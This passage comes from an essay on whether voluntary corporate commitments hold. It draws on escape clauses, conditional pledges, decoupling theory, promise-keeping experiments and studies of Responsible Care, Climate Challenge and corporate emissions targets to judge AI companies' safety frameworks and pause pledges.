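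An escape clause lets an organisation set aside its commitment in exceptional circumstances. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains that the difficulty is allowing such exceptions without letting the whole commitment collapse. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, and a politician might invoke a clause covering "exceptional circumstances" to help win re-election. Attaching a penalty to the clause's use helps, because an organisation will then use it only when it badly needs to.

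Suppose that in the data centre example, stopping at the threshold still costs the company 12 in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth it costs 200, because criminals are attacking the company's customers and the new model is the best defence. The state will approve the data centre if the company is at least 80% likely to stop.

| Arrangement | What the company does at the threshold | Does the state approve? | Company's average gain |
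|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | Always stops | Yes | 20 − 10.8 − 20 = −10.8 |
| Free discretion | Never stops | No | 0 |
| Escape clause that costs 30 to use | Stops nine times in ten | Yes | 20 − 10.8 − 3 = 6.2 |

Both sides can accept the escape clause, whereas the company would never agree to the rigid rule and the state would never accept free discretion. The price of using the clause must be more than 12, or the company would pay it every time, and less than 92, or the company would do better without the data centre. The clause's advantage over the rigid rule shrinks if emergencies are rare. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the company would gain about 7.8 on average under the rigid rule and 8.0 with the escape clause, and even a small risk of abuse would make the rigid rule preferable.

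Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, made a similar comparison for governments that fix their exchange rates. His results suggest that the charge has to fall on whoever makes the decision. His example is a cut to the policymaker's salary that goes to the government's budget, which hurts only the policymaker. A charge of 30 to an AI company's shareholders might not deter a chief executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

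His larger worry is that an escape clause can fail because people expect it to. If workers think a government will devalue its currency, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and gives the government more reason to devalue. The same could happen to an AI company. If rivals expect it to pay the 30 and continue, they may speed up their own work, and the cost of stopping may rise from 12 to 40. The company will then pay and continue, as its rivals expected. The same clause might have produced a pause at a company that its rivals trusted, so a company with a poor reputation needs a clause that costs more to invoke.

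For many institutions, the main penalty for abandoning a commitment is the reaction of whoever is watching. Lohmann argues that audiences differ in which breaches they notice and how severely they can punish them. Voters can throw out a government, but they notice only simple breaches, such as the dismissal of a central banker. Specialists can tell a justified exception from an excuse, but there are too few of them to do much damage. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, regularly missed its published target for the money supply, explained why to the specialists who followed it, and kept its reputation. It also had more powerful protectors in the regional governments, which appointed most of its council, so the national government could change the bank's structure only slowly and with some political damage to itself.

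Few powerful groups defend frontier safety frameworks. A company could address this by tying its commitment to an event newspapers would report, such as dismissing a named auditor, or by promising three months' notice before it weakens the policy. Notice would give employees, customers and legislators time to object while the old policy still applied.

### Promises with conditions

If-then commitments are flexible in another way, because they require relatively little of a company until a model reaches the named capability. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives an example. If a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the company would have to prevent users from getting that advice and terrorists from stealing the model. If it could not do both, it should not release the model or even store it.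 The primer suggests that such a commitment could appeal both to people who expect this capability soon and to people who doubt it will ever arrive.

If-then commitments appeal even to sceptics, who can sign because they expect the commitment to require almost nothing of them. But if a model reaches the threshold, the obligations all take effect at once, when the model is most valuable. An if-then commitment is therefore especially prone to time inconsistency, where a company has reason to make a promise but later has reason to break it, unless something besides the company's good intentions makes the company keep it.

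It can also be hard to tell when a model has reached the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the ideal test would be to ask novices to make a weapon with the model's help, which companies obviously can't do. They mostly rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A low score suggests that a model is not dangerous, but a high score doesn't prove that it is, so a company can still argue that its model is below the threshold when it has the most reason to do so. Some companies leave a buffer by acting when a model gets near the threshold, though they must then decide what counts as near.

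Schelling argued that if the limits of a threat are vague, both sides will find reasons not to enforce it when the time comes, because enforcement would hurt them both. In his example, an American agency promised in 1950 to give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked whether it kept its word. Similarly, outsiders can't check whether an AI company has delayed training for as long as it promised if the company hasn't published the date the delay is measured from.

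His solution was to attach the penalty to something visible, even if that made it somewhat arbitrary, as when a law punishes people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. An AI company could promise to stop whenever a model scores above 60% on a named test run by outsiders. Such a rule would sometimes stop a harmless model, but it would let others check whether the company had kept its promise. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allowed more discretion. If a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols".

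Companies can also make their promises conditional on one another, each agreeing to stop if its rivals do. They usually want this condition because of competition, and Anthropic's removal of its own pause pledge in 2026 suggests how hard it is to sustain a promise without one. If a company would lose 12 by stopping alone but only 3 by stopping along with its rivals, and it values the pause itself at 5, it can sincerely promise to join a pause even though it would not stop alone.

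However, such a pledge may never take effect. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 50% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is about 6%. A promise that would lower the company's payoff by 3 if kept therefore lowers it by less than 0.2 on average. A company that places no value on a pause can sign for the publicity, then help make the condition fail by opposing inspections or lobbying against a law that would bind everyone.

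A company can write the condition so that it is more likely to be met. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, was to take effect once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Russia's ratification in November 2004 met the condition, and the treaty took effect the following February. Everyone could count the ratifications, and the treaty did not need every country to join. An AI company that names the rivals it has in mind, accepts an outsider's judgement of whether they have stopped, and helps to pay for the inspections has made a much stronger promise than a company that will stop when it considers its rivals' efforts "adequate".

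Even then, each company would gain by cheating while the others kept their word. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated, so Schelling suggests they take turns giving small amounts, which limits what either can lose. AI companies could similarly begin with a one-week halt to a single kind of training, check on each other, and extend the halt only if everyone had complied.

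### Trapped by their own arguments

All of these devices depend on somebody choosing to be bound. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999) that concessions can also bind rulers who did not intend to be bound. Their "spiral model" describes how a repressive government may come to respect human rights in five phases: repression, denial, tactical concessions, prescriptive status (the government accepts the norms as valid and writes them into law) and behaviour consistent with the rules.

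In the denial phase, the government says that its treatment of prisoners is nobody else's business. As foreign pressure grows, it frees a few prisoners or sets up a human rights commission, hoping to get its aid back. These concessions are called tactical because the government has not changed its mind. But the freed prisoners start to organise, and the commission receives complaints. In defending its record, the government also shifts from arguing that the norms don't apply to arguing that it has obeyed them. Its opponents can then point out where it breaks the norms it claims to follow. By the time the rulers realise that they have lost control of the process, a return to open repression may do them more harm than further reform.

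The book tested the model on eleven countries. Poland, Chile and South Africa moved most or all of the way to compliance. In Tunisia, President Ben Ali adopted the language of human rights after taking power in 1987, but his government became more repressive. Many of the successes came as the Cold War was ending, when governments had other reasons to change. A 2013 sequel gave more attention to what makes a government likely to keep its promises, including its dependence on foreign money, concern for its reputation, and control over the officials who must carry out those promises.

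An AI company could follow the same path. It might admit outside testers to relieve short-term pressure. A year later, the testers are publishing their findings, its own engineers are quoting the testing policy in meetings, and its executives have repeatedly insisted that the tests are thorough. But a company can end a tester's contract or replace its engineers more easily than a government can replace its citizens. The spiral model therefore gives more reason for optimism about companies whose critics have some protection from dismissal.

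Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made a gentler version of the argument in a 2013 paper on "aspirational talk". They suggested that a company can help bring about ideals it does not yet live up to by announcing them, because managers and employees start to measure their work against what was announced. They also warned that if critics punish every gap between words and deeds, companies will talk only about what they have already done. Their case was theoretical, and they did not estimate how often talk leads to action.

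*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) looks for something similar in banking by studying the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard that ten banks launched in 2003 after campaigns against the dams, mines and pipelines they financed. Banks that adopt it agree to assess the environmental and social risks of large projects before lending. An earlier paper on the same standard, *Von rhetorischer zu organisationaler Realität?* (Schoeneborn, Haack and Wickert, 2011), distinguishes its breadth from its depth. A standard can spread to many banks without changing much about what any of them does.

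Haack and colleagues examined the stories that banks and their critics told about the standard, and how those stories could bring policy and practice closer together. "Creeping commitment" is the idea that a bank may sign for appearances, then gradually take on obligations it did not plan as it defends its membership and others come to rely on it.

The campaign group BankTrack applied the kind of pressure this requires. When the banks drafted a third version of the principles, BankTrack complained that they claimed to follow the "gold standard" while financing tar sands, coal-fired power stations and Arctic drilling. Campaigners could hold the banks to that claim, but it had not stopped the lending, and the draft had taken fifteen months of talks.

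### Policies that stay on paper

Sociologists have a well-developed theory of why this pressure may achieve nothing. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal policies because society expects them to, and that following those policies faithfully would often interfere with the work. Organisations avoid this conflict by "decoupling" policy from practice. They keep the policy, which earns them approval, but let their staff work as before. They also describe their goals vaguely, leave details to professionals and avoid close inspection, while everyone politely assumes good faith.

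On this account, a company's practice may never catch up with its policy, because the gap between them suits everyone involved. Critics may even help to maintain the gap if the company responds to each complaint by writing another policy or enlarging the department that answers complaints. An AI company, for example, could employ a sincere and busy safety team whose reports never reach the people who set launch dates.

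Decoupling can mean that an organisation ignores its own policies. In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second kind, in which an organisation carries out its policies in full but they have little effect on the goal. They argued that the growth of outside monitoring makes this second kind more common. An AI company might run every test in its framework and publish hundreds of pages of results, even though the tests barely measure the danger. An auditor who checked only whether the tests were run would find full compliance.

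Organizations do sometimes start following policies they had ignored. Tim Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an American elementary school where teachers had largely been free to disregard official demands for accountability. A new principal began to enforce those demands by watching lessons and checking the teachers' work. This caused turmoil, as teachers lost routines they understood and fought to get them back. The demands took effect because someone with authority chose to inspect, not because the staff gradually adopted them.

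András Tilcsik's study of a post-communist government agency, also published in 2010, gives more support to creeping commitment. The agency adopted a modern budgeting procedure for show but kept allocating money the old way. To keep up appearances, it hired people trained in the new methods. They believed in the procedure and began to use it as older officials left and they gained influence. So a purely ceremonial policy can bring in the people who later put it into practice. The reverse could happen at an AI company that hires safety researchers for their reputations and loses them when they find they have no say. Outsiders can partly track this by noting whether the people who run a safety policy move into jobs that control launches or leave the company.

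### The banks that left

Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, four of the largest American banks, withdrew from the Equator Principles in early 2024. Citigroup had helped found the standard, and the others had been members for well over a decade. Their withdrawal suggests that a bank does not become locked in simply by staying a member for a long time.

The banks' audience had changed. For years, most of the pressure on them had come from environmental campaigners. By 2024, Republican officials in several states were accusing the banks of putting climate politics ahead of business, and some states had passed laws that threatened to end state business with banks they judged hostile to oil and gas. Breaking an old promise is much less embarrassing in front of people who disliked it. Creeping commitment seems to depend on an audience that wants the commitment kept, and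 a company cannot count on having the same audience for twenty years.

The departures are weaker evidence about what the banks do. At least some of them said the principles would continue to inform their own policies. That could have been politeness, or the procedures could have become routine enough to continue without membership. Comparing the projects these banks financed before and after 2024 with those financed by banks that stayed would help show which, but this is harder now that the four have left a scheme that requires members to report on their lending. The four exits are also not independent tests, because the banks faced the same politicians at the same time. More than a hundred other institutions, most outside the United States, remained members.

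### When a concession hardens

These theories disagree about what holds a concession in place, so they direct an observer to different facts about a company.

| Theory | A concession hardens if | It stays weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate binding | Breaking it would cost the decision-maker more than keeping it | The company can privately persuade whoever holds the penalty to waive it |
| Spiral model | It gives critics room to organise, and the company depends on outsiders who support them | The company can remove its critics or find other backers |
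| Aspirational talk and creeping commitment | People inside and outside the company go on treating its words as a standard | Its most important audience would welcome a retreat |
| Decoupling | Someone with authority inspects the work, or believers in the policy gain control of it | The company gets all the approval it needs by having a policy |

These theories also have conflicting implications for how critics should treat a company whose policy is more ambitious than its practice. Christensen and his colleagues would have critics tolerate the gap for a while. The spiral model suggests that critics should keep pressing, while decoupling theory suggests that neither patience nor pressure will do much good unless someone can see the company's work. Access to that work seems the most useful demand, since critics need it to tell whether the gap is closing. Critics who punish every shortfall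 give companies a reason to promise little. They would do better to reserve punishment for companies that quietly rewrite a promise, and to go easier on those that miss a target, admit it and keep the target unchanged.

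## Experiments on promises, partial reforms and backing down

In standard game theory, a promise changes nothing if there is no penalty for breaking it, because a selfish person will break it as soon as they benefit from doing so. People in experiments keep their promises more often than this theory predicts, at least when only small sums of money are at stake.

### Does giving one's word change anything?

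In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had 230 pairs of people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game once for real money. Each pair had a recipient and a decider. The recipient could end the game, which gave both players $5, or let the decider choose the outcome. The decider could take $14 and leave the recipient nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the recipient $12 unless it came up 1. A recipient who got nothing never learned whether the decider had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

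The share of deciders who chose to roll was 44% when nobody could send messages and 67% when deciders could first write the recipient a note. In a version that paid $7 each for walking away, the shares were 25% and 49%. Notes from recipients to deciders made no significant difference. Across the two versions in which deciders could write, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

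An observer can calculate a likelihood ratio from these results rather than guess it. Of the 52 deciders who rolled, 38 (73%) had promised to, compared with 10 of the 39 (26%) who didn't roll. The ratio is about 2.9, which makes a promise strong evidence even though making one required no sacrifice. A recipient who read a promise should have raised their estimate that the decider would roll from 57% to 79%.

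The form of the promise also matters. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form notes with a bare promise that deciders could choose whether to send. People then behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. Companies may likewise feel less bound by a standard joint statement than by a promise they have explained in their own words, though a small laboratory game is weak evidence for this.

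### Conscience or other people's expectations

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving others less than those others expected. In their model, a decider who takes the $14 suffers guilt worth

10 × sensitivity to guilt × how likely the decider thinks the recipient considers a roll

The decider gains $4 by taking the money, so they will roll if avoiding the guilt of taking it is worth more than $4 to them. A decider with a guilt sensitivity of 0.5 will roll only if they think the recipient is more than 80% confident that they will. A promise works by raising that confidence. In all five versions of the experiment, deciders who rolled gave higher estimates of recipients' confidence than deciders who didn't.

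But the deciders' beliefs could have resulted from their choices. Someone who already intends to roll may assume that the recipient expects it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, therefore tried to separate the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange messages in pairs before they knew who would be the decider. He then gave half the deciders a new recipient and let them read that person's earlier conversation. Recipients did not know whether he had switched their partner, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to expect a roll either way.

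| Share of deciders who rolled | Same partner | New partner, whom someone else had promised a roll | New partner, whom nobody had promised a roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider had promised to roll** | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| **Decider had not promised** | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders who had made a promise kept it more often when they were paired with the person they had made it to. When someone else had made the promise, deciders thought the recipient expected more, but they were no more likely to choose the option that helped the recipient. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, not only to avoid disappointing others.

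The table also suggests that making a promise changed how deciders treated the person they had promised, rather than showing that they were more generous in general. Deciders who had promised their old partner a roll were no more likely than the rest to roll when given a new partner. A promise was also weaker evidence that a decider would roll than it was in California, because about 80% of deciders made one. Among deciders who kept their partners, the likelihood ratio was only about 1.2.

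A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's safety pledge is in a similar position to Vanberg's switched deciders. The public still expects the company to keep the pledge, but the new chief executive never made it. If the parallel holds, a pledge is less likely to last after the person who made it leaves. The parallel is imperfect because a new chief executive speaks for the company that made the promise, whereas Vanberg's students owed nothing to a partner who had received a stranger's promise.

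Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, objected that Vanberg had tested expectations only where the decider had not created them. In their experiment, 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a similar game in which the decider might be unable to pay. After the decider had sent a message, both players learned whether the chance that the decider could pay was five in six or one in six. A recipient who fully trusted the decider could expect $10 on average in the first case and $2 in the second. Only the decider then learned whether payment was possible.

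Deciders who had promised to pay, and were able to, gave an average of $7.08 when the recipient had reason to expect a lot and $6.48 when the recipient had reason to expect little. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference among deciders who had made no promise was not. Each decider chose an amount for both cases, which may have encouraged some to choose different amounts. However, Ederer and Stremitzer cite a similar result from an experiment that gave each person only one case.

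They propose that people care about disappointing others, but mainly when their own promise supports the expectation. That would also fit Vanberg's results. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues still considered the overall picture incomplete in *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018).

The dispute bears on how much harm public cynicism does. If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, AI companies can more easily break their word to a public that expects nothing from them. The Los Angeles result suggests that this effect is real but modest. When the amount a trusting recipient could expect fell by four-fifths, promisers gave only about 8% less.

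None of these rates can be applied directly to companies. Breaking a promise in Santa Barbara gained the decider $4, and the same person made the promise and decided whether to keep it. An AI company could gain billions by breaking its word, its directors answer to investors, and so many people may share the decision that nobody feels they have personally broken a promise. The experiments also left out most of the outside pressures that help keep companies honest. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the Santa Barbara experiment in which even the experimenters could not link choices to people. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. The students were therefore probably acting on conscience rather than protecting their reputations, but a company that keeps a promise in public may be doing either.

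### Partial reforms and the demand for rules

In Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), a firm restrains itself to avoid a stricter law. A company that does this gains only if its restraint reduces other people's demand for that law.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how three groups that call for environmental regulation respond when firms adopt voluntary environmental programmes. The groups were voters, government officials and activists, who were reached with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

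Like voters, activists and officials responded this way, even though they might have been expected to recognize a token gesture. In an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra described firms as trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary. Firms would want to send that message whether their commitments were lasting or tactical.

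The importance of full participation is a reason to be cautious about joint pledges. If the same pattern holds for AI, a pledge signed by every leading company would weaken support for a law more than the same pledge from one company. Signatories would also have a reason to keep the terms easy so that reluctant rivals would join. But if one prominent company refused to sign, much of the demand for a law might remain.

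These experiments don't show that the participants were fooled, because it is reasonable to want less government action on the rest of a problem if a voluntary programme solves half of it. To find out whether people are too easily satisfied, researchers would have to compare people's reactions to programmes that firms carried out with their reactions to programmes that firms later dropped. Researchers could also test whether support for regulation recovers after a firm withdraws, since a quick recovery would mean that a company gains only a delay from a tactical concession.

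There is also evidence that corporate action can have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which discusses work by Malhotra and his colleagues, describes two studies of public support for laws that would require what companies had already begun to do. Announcing the companies' changes could increase that support, although the effect depended on people's politics.

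The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Seeing a company adopt a practice could persuade people that requiring it is feasible, while making a much stricter law seem unnecessary. An AI company that publishes its safety tests might increase support for a law requiring every company to publish them, but reduce support for a law requiring a government licence to train a model. The political effect of a concession may therefore depend on which law is being proposed.

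### What audiences punish

A tied-hands commitment depends on somebody punishing a breach, and in 2007 Michael Tomz tested whether the public would. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, even though he stayed out in both versions. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost.

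Tomz found that the penalty for backing down was larger if the president had first gone further, for instance by displaying force as well as threatening it. The penalty was especially clear among politically active people. By analogy, a company that has hired auditors and postponed a launch might lose more by going back on its commitment than one that has only published a promise.

Safety commitments are usually promises not to do something, so a closer parallel is a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Jack Levy and colleagues tested this reversal in 2015 and found that the public punished it too.

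Part of the penalty for backing down may be disapproval of the original threat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out in 2016 that some people disapprove of a president for making a threat at all, so comparing an empty threat with no threat can't separate that disapproval from disapproval of the retreat. Companies also have divided audiences, as the American banks did when they left the Equator Principles.

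In survey experiments published in 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president lost less approval for backing down if he said new information had changed his mind. The smaller penalty is sensible if he really learned something, but a president who was bluffing can give the same reason.

AI companies are well placed to use this excuse because much of the evidence about their models is private. A company could announce that new tests show a safeguard is no longer needed, and few outsiders could contradict it. If the audience accepts this explanation without seeing the tests, breaking the promise does the company less harm.

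The closest experiments on companies come from a 2009 paper on corporate hypocrisy by Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz. Participants read about an invented retailer whose conduct contradicted its statements about social responsibility. They judged the retailer more hypocritical when the statement came before the bad conduct than when it came after. Perceived hypocrisy also worsened their overall view of the company. More abstract wording could soften the reaction, and so could preparing people for a possible lapse.

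These results give companies an incentive to make vague promises and to warn early that they may fall short. This is one more reason to give extra credit to a specific promise with few caveats. But some caveats are honest, and a company that admits it may miss a deadline may still intend to meet it.

Disapproval in a survey also doesn't necessarily lead to much lost revenue. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year and drops a safety pledge. Disapproval among its customers rises by 16 percentage points, as it did among Tomz's respondents, and one in 20 of the newly disapproving customers leaves. If all customers spend the same amount, the company loses 0.8% of its revenue, or $80 million a year. If dropping the pledge lets it release a model early and earn an extra $500 million, that gain covers about six years of losses.

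The percentage of customers who leave, which is invented here, matters more than the percentage who disapprove. It depends on whether customers have another supplier, how much switching would cost, and whether that supplier has kept a similar pledge. The reaction of a few people may also matter more than the average, because a company could ignore millions of disapproving strangers but find it hard to replace a research team that resigned or a lender that refused to renew a loan.

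## Large samples: what became of voluntary pledges in other industries

Survey experiments measure how people react to a broken pledge, but not how often companies break one. To learn that, researchers have examined the records of hundreds or thousands of firms. They have most often studied pollution, because governments make factories report it. It is hard to compare firms that pledge with firms that don't, because a firm that pledges may have been about to improve anyway, or may be trying to make up for a bad record.

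### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment.

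King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's reported emissions by how toxic the chemicals were, then compared the total with the amount expected from a facility of that size making similar products. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members of the programme were dirtier than non-members at the start and improved more slowly afterwards. After 1990, members improved no faster than they had before the programme, while other firms sped up.

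This doesn't prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. Members might, for instance, have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm only with itself, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left after 1990, so that test relied on few cases. They were more confident that the programme had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it.

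Non-members are also an imperfect comparison group, because the programme may have affected them. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn attention to the firms outside it, which then cleaned up. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the good the pledge did.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that firms choose to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and looked for factors that would lead a firm to join the programme without affecting pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join. Dow's Louisiana plant would then belong to the programme too, though nobody in Louisiana had pressed for it. Comparing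 such plants with similar plants outside the programme should come closer to measuring the effect of membership itself.

On this comparison, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is not robust. The earlier version of the paper covered 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee, and found no significant effect on average, with plausible effects ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Before correcting for which firms joined, it found a much larger gap between members and non-members, so most of that gap reflected the kind of firm that signed up. Both versions assume, perhaps wrongly, that a firm doesn't apply what it learns about cutting pollution at one plant to its other plants. But neither found that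 the programme reduced pollution on average.

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used data on 2,963 plants and concluded that membership made accidents less likely. One possible reason is that companies follow a shared code more faithfully when it serves them directly. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from ordinary pollution. If the same holds for AI companies, they will keep promises to protect their model weights from theft more reliably than promises to protect other people from misuse.

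Responsible Care has changed since these studies. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article in the student newspaper Duke Chronicle, the programme's defenders responded to the pollution research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. By 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, every participant needed an independent certificate. The pollution results therefore apply to the programme without audits. The research may have helped bring about the audits. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

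### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

American electricity companies made a similar offer in the 1990s. President Clinton had promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable limits on emissions. The industry and the Department of Energy set up Climate Challenge, in which each company wrote its own target, reported on it every year and could leave at any time without penalty. Both sides said openly that voluntary cuts might make regulation unnecessary.

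Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 large utilities that together produced 61% of the country's electricity. Sixty-two joined a voluntary agreement at a public ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Between 1996 and 2000, the early joiners cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-participants, but the late joiners and participants as a whole did not.

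The two groups joined in different circumstances. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. These companies spent more on dealing with regulators, were more often among the largest sellers in their states, and had already invested more in pollution control. Late joiners had invested even less in pollution control than the companies that stayed out. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group listed the utility Virginia Power among the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that companies' promises added up to almost half of the cuts the country had pledged. Ten of the 18 late agreements date from 1997 or 1998, when a company could avoid criticism by signing and expect nobody to notice if it did not contribute.

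The size of the early joiners' lead is doubtful. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe it as a 14.1% decrease, but in their example a utility goes from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour to 0.204, a fall of 70%. The 14.1% appears to be the 70% divided by five years. A utility could hardly cut its emissions rate by 70% in five years without replacing most of its power stations, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

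It is also unclear whether joining contributed to the cuts. The early joiners were under more pressure and had started investing before the programme existed, so they might have made the same cuts without it. The researchers adjusted for the characteristics that made a company likely to join, but could not adjust for plans that managers had kept private.

Even so, the split between early and late joiners helps an observer who only wants to predict what a company will do. If Delmas and Montes-Sancho had reported only the average for all participants, the programme would have looked like a uniform failure. Observers of AI companies should likewise ask who helped write a pledge and who signed once refusing had become awkward.

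### Targets that disappeared

Responsible Care and Climate Challenge had few measurable requirements. Corporate emissions targets are more specific because they specify an amount and a year. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies whose targets fell due in 2020. The companies had reported them to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from businesses. Each target covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought, and ran for more than three years.

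| What happened to the target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported meeting it | 633 | 60.8% |
| The company reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| The company stopped reporting on it before saying how it ended | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair belongs to the last group. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when 2020 arrived. It had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

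Some companies that stopped reporting on a target had replaced it with a harder one, and overall the companies that stopped reporting cut their emissions about as much as those that reported success. But they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. Where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from a company's disclosed emissions, 63% of the disappeared targets would have failed. Among companies that reported to the end, only 12% admitted missing their targets. If the 63% applied to all 320 companies that stopped reporting, about 28% of the whole sample would have missed their targets, rather than the 8.5% that said so.

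A company's silence about its target was therefore a much worse sign than it looked, and almost nobody noticed it. Jiang and colleagues found no press coverage of any disappeared target and coverage of only three of the 88 admitted failures. All three companies had acknowledged the failure in their own sustainability reports. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, all announcing success.

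To see whether companies were penalized for missing their targets, the researchers compared them with companies that met theirs, before and after the results came out. They found no significant difference in share prices, media sentiment, shareholder proposals or most environmental ratings, though one rating did fall for companies that had missed easy targets. By contrast, media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when the companies first announced their targets.

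The few publicised failures suggest that publicity matters. After adjusting for market movements, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6% and 4% in the days around news articles about their missed targets. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are far too few to show that publicity was the cause, and both had been open about missing their targets. If observers punish only the failures that companies admit, other companies have a reason to stop reporting.

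The typical company might do worse than these results suggest, because companies that set 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. The researchers relied on companies' own statements of success, but checked that those companies had cut emissions more than the ones that failed. They left out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, so they may have undercounted disappearances. The pandemic disrupted 2020, but only 15% of the disappearances happened that year, so it can't explain most of them.

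A promise for 2050 is even harder to judge. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) point out that it isn't obvious whether a long-term net-zero target should change what a company does in the near term. A lack of early progress could mean the target is for show, or that the company plans to act later. A dated interim target removes some of this ambiguity, provided someone keeps the original wording and checks whether the company met it.

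### Restraint under political pressure

Some companies restrain themselves because of a political threat, and observers can see what they do once it fades. American drug companies faced such a threat in the early 1990s, when their prices had been rising much faster than inflation. Merck promised in 1990 to keep its average price increases at or below inflation, and other companies made similar promises as President Clinton's health reform plan approached. In 1993 their trade association asked the Justice Department to approve a joint pledge. The department refused, because competitors who agree on prices can break antitrust law even if they agree to keep them low.

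In a 2006 paper, *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, Sara Fisher Ellison and Catherine Wolfram compared drug companies that had more to lose from price regulation with those that had less. The more vulnerable companies were more likely to take steps to head off regulation, most notably by settling on similar percentage price increases. We would expect this if the threat of regulation, rather than a change of heart, was holding prices down. But the more vulnerable companies also sold different drugs to different customers than the others did, and those differences may explain some of the pattern.

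Retail drug prices did not immediately return to their old rate of increase after Clinton's reform collapsed in 1994, but this is a poor test of whether the companies' restraint was tactical. Insurers were by then bargaining harder for discounts, which left companies less room to raise prices whatever they had intended, so it would be easy to credit the pledges with restraint that insurers had imposed. The pledges also covered only price increases on existing drugs, which left companies free to launch new ones at high prices.

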